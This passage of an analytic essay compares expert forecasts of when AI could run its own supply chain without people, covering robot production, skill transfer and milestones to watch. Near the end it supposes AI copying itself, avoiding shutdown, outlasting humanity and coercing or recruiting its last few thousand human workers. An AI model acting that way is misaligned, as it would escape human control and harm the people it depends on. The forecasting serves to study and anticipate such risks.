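Medians also don't add up in the way the table suggests, as Redwood Research explains. Suppose each of three stages has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking 20, and that the stages are independent. The median for each is two years, which adds up to six. But the chance that all three are short is:

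0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

The median total is 24 years, because at least one of the stages will probably be long. Lee's 50 years could come from three stages with fairly short medians and some chance of very long delays, in which case 25 years is too high an estimate for physical work. The effect is smaller if fast progress in one stage speeds up the next, as Greenblatt expects. He estimates a median of about 1.75 years between research parity and AI that outperforms top experts, though his median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart.

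### Skills, companies and factories

Cotra's estimate of a short second stage depends on research ability carrying over to physical work. Planned Obsolescence predicts that AI systems produced by an automated research programme could learn a new skill from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. They could then learn mining, electrical engineering and chip-making without years of recorded examples. Kokotajlo also expects the need for so much data to disappear soon after AI takes over research.

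Greenblatt's experiments in early 2026 give some reason for doubt. He set AI agents to work on two large software projects whose results they could test easily and often, and they did what looked like 3–12 months of useful human work. On an AI research task where people had already found most of the improvements, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue, and he thinks good judgement in one field doesn't yet carry over well to others.

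Physical repair partly resembles both tasks. A technician can usually check easily whether a pump is working. But each attempted repair takes time and may break the pump, so a robot can't try a thousand fixes as a program can. Practising in simulation would help if the simulated pump behaved like the real one. AI has improved since Greenblatt's experiments, so the experiments are better evidence that skill transfers unevenly than of how much AI could do now.

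Companies might also leave the last tasks to people, as Lee expects, because hiring people is cheaper than automating those tasks. Cotra expects companies to automate them too, partly because earlier AI systems will already be running much of the industry and companies could quickly replace them with better ones. Cotra is probably right if a shortage of workers holds up production, but a company gains little by replacing its last few workers if labor is plentiful and cheap.

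Cotra and Lee agree more about manufacturing than their predicted dates suggest. Cotra asked whether extrapolating would be right if everyone agreed that robots had bodies as good as ours and that production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing becomes very predictable once such growth begins, though he would still worry about repairs. They disagree about whether this growth has begun. Denain and Rivière distrust the current trend in humanoid production, but they say it is faster than the early growth of many other products and that makers have invested little in automated production lines so far.

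The timeline also depends on how many robots AI would need. If humanoid production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, factories would have made about 6 million by the end of 2032. That might be enough if Cotra is right that millions of robots could support a large AI population, but it would be far too few if AI needed the 100 million to a billion that Lee has in mind.

### What would change their minds

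In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of whether debate and new evidence could reduce disagreement between forecasters. The researchers recruited 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups then worked together to find the questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their forecasts.

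Neither group moved much towards the other. One of their best questions was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself, get resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40% on a question that covered large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Much of their disagreement, like Cotra and Lee's, was therefore about how soon AI might cause a disaster.

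Cotra and Lee named more specific evidence to look for over two or three years.

| Observation | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Robots get much better at handling unexpected changes around them | On track | Earlier date, if faster than he expected |
| General-purpose robotics makes no progress | Later date, unless another technology replaces robots | Fits his forecast (inferred) |
| Humanoids multiply quickly and are cheap and easy to repair, even with poor hands | Earlier date (inferred) | A sign that he is wrong |
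| Specialised machines take over more of the work, but few companies use humanoids | On track | A sign that people will remain essential |
| Machines take over little more of the work of making chips and power | Later date | Fits his forecast (inferred) |

Both forecasters could claim the same result in the fourth row as support. Cotra counts any machine that takes over a human task as progress, whereas Lee is looking for humanoids that replace whole workers. To tell who was right, someone would have to count the people still needed after each new machine arrived.

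Cotra also wants to know why robot hands are poor. If engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the problem would be cost, and costs usually fall as production grows. If they couldn't build one at any price, progress would depend on a new invention, and nobody can predict when that would come. She wants to see separate graphs of the quality of the hands and the number of robots being made.

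Some impressive results would do little to help decide between them. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and do other simple physical tasks, even though his median for full automation is 2040. A robot folding laundry would be less informative than a robot that did the job every day for a year without an engineer nearby.

### Needing fewer people

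Cotra calls self-sufficient AI a fairly late milestone and thinks less demanding ones may matter more to governments. Her definition requires a population of AI systems that could grow indefinitely. It would have to find new raw materials as old ones ran out and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. To outlast humanity by only a few years, AI systems would need much less, mainly electricity, repairs and a large stock of chips.

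Another weaker milestone is AI that still needs people but no longer needs their expertise, because it can direct untrained workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks it would still need tens of millions of these workers. But each would be easier to replace than a chip engineer is now, so a strike by a small group of specialists would no longer do much harm.

Cotra asked Lee about AI that needed only a thousand such workers. He replied that if a thousand bodies were enough, AI could use bad robots and constantly repair or replace them. Suppose a robot costs $1 million and lasts a week. Filling 1,000 jobs with such robots would cost:

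1,000 × 52 × $1 million = $52 billion a year

Large technology companies spend more than that on data centres. Filling 50 million jobs in the same way would cost $2,600 trillion a year, many times the output of the world economy. So if Lee is right, AI would need tens of millions of people for a long time, but once it needed only a few thousand, it might replace them quickly. This assumes that even a bad robot could do every remaining job for a week. If no robot could do some of those jobs, AI could still depend on a few thousand people for years.

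The years when AI still needed a few thousand workers might be dangerous, because so few people would be easier to coerce or recruit than tens of millions. A government that watched only for full independence could miss the point when workers lost most of their power to stop the machines.

It might be hard to tell when AI had passed even the final milestone. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them. Companies could partly test this by keeping all staff out of a data centre or chip factory for a month and recording what failed. They would learn less about outside suppliers, which would still have human workers.
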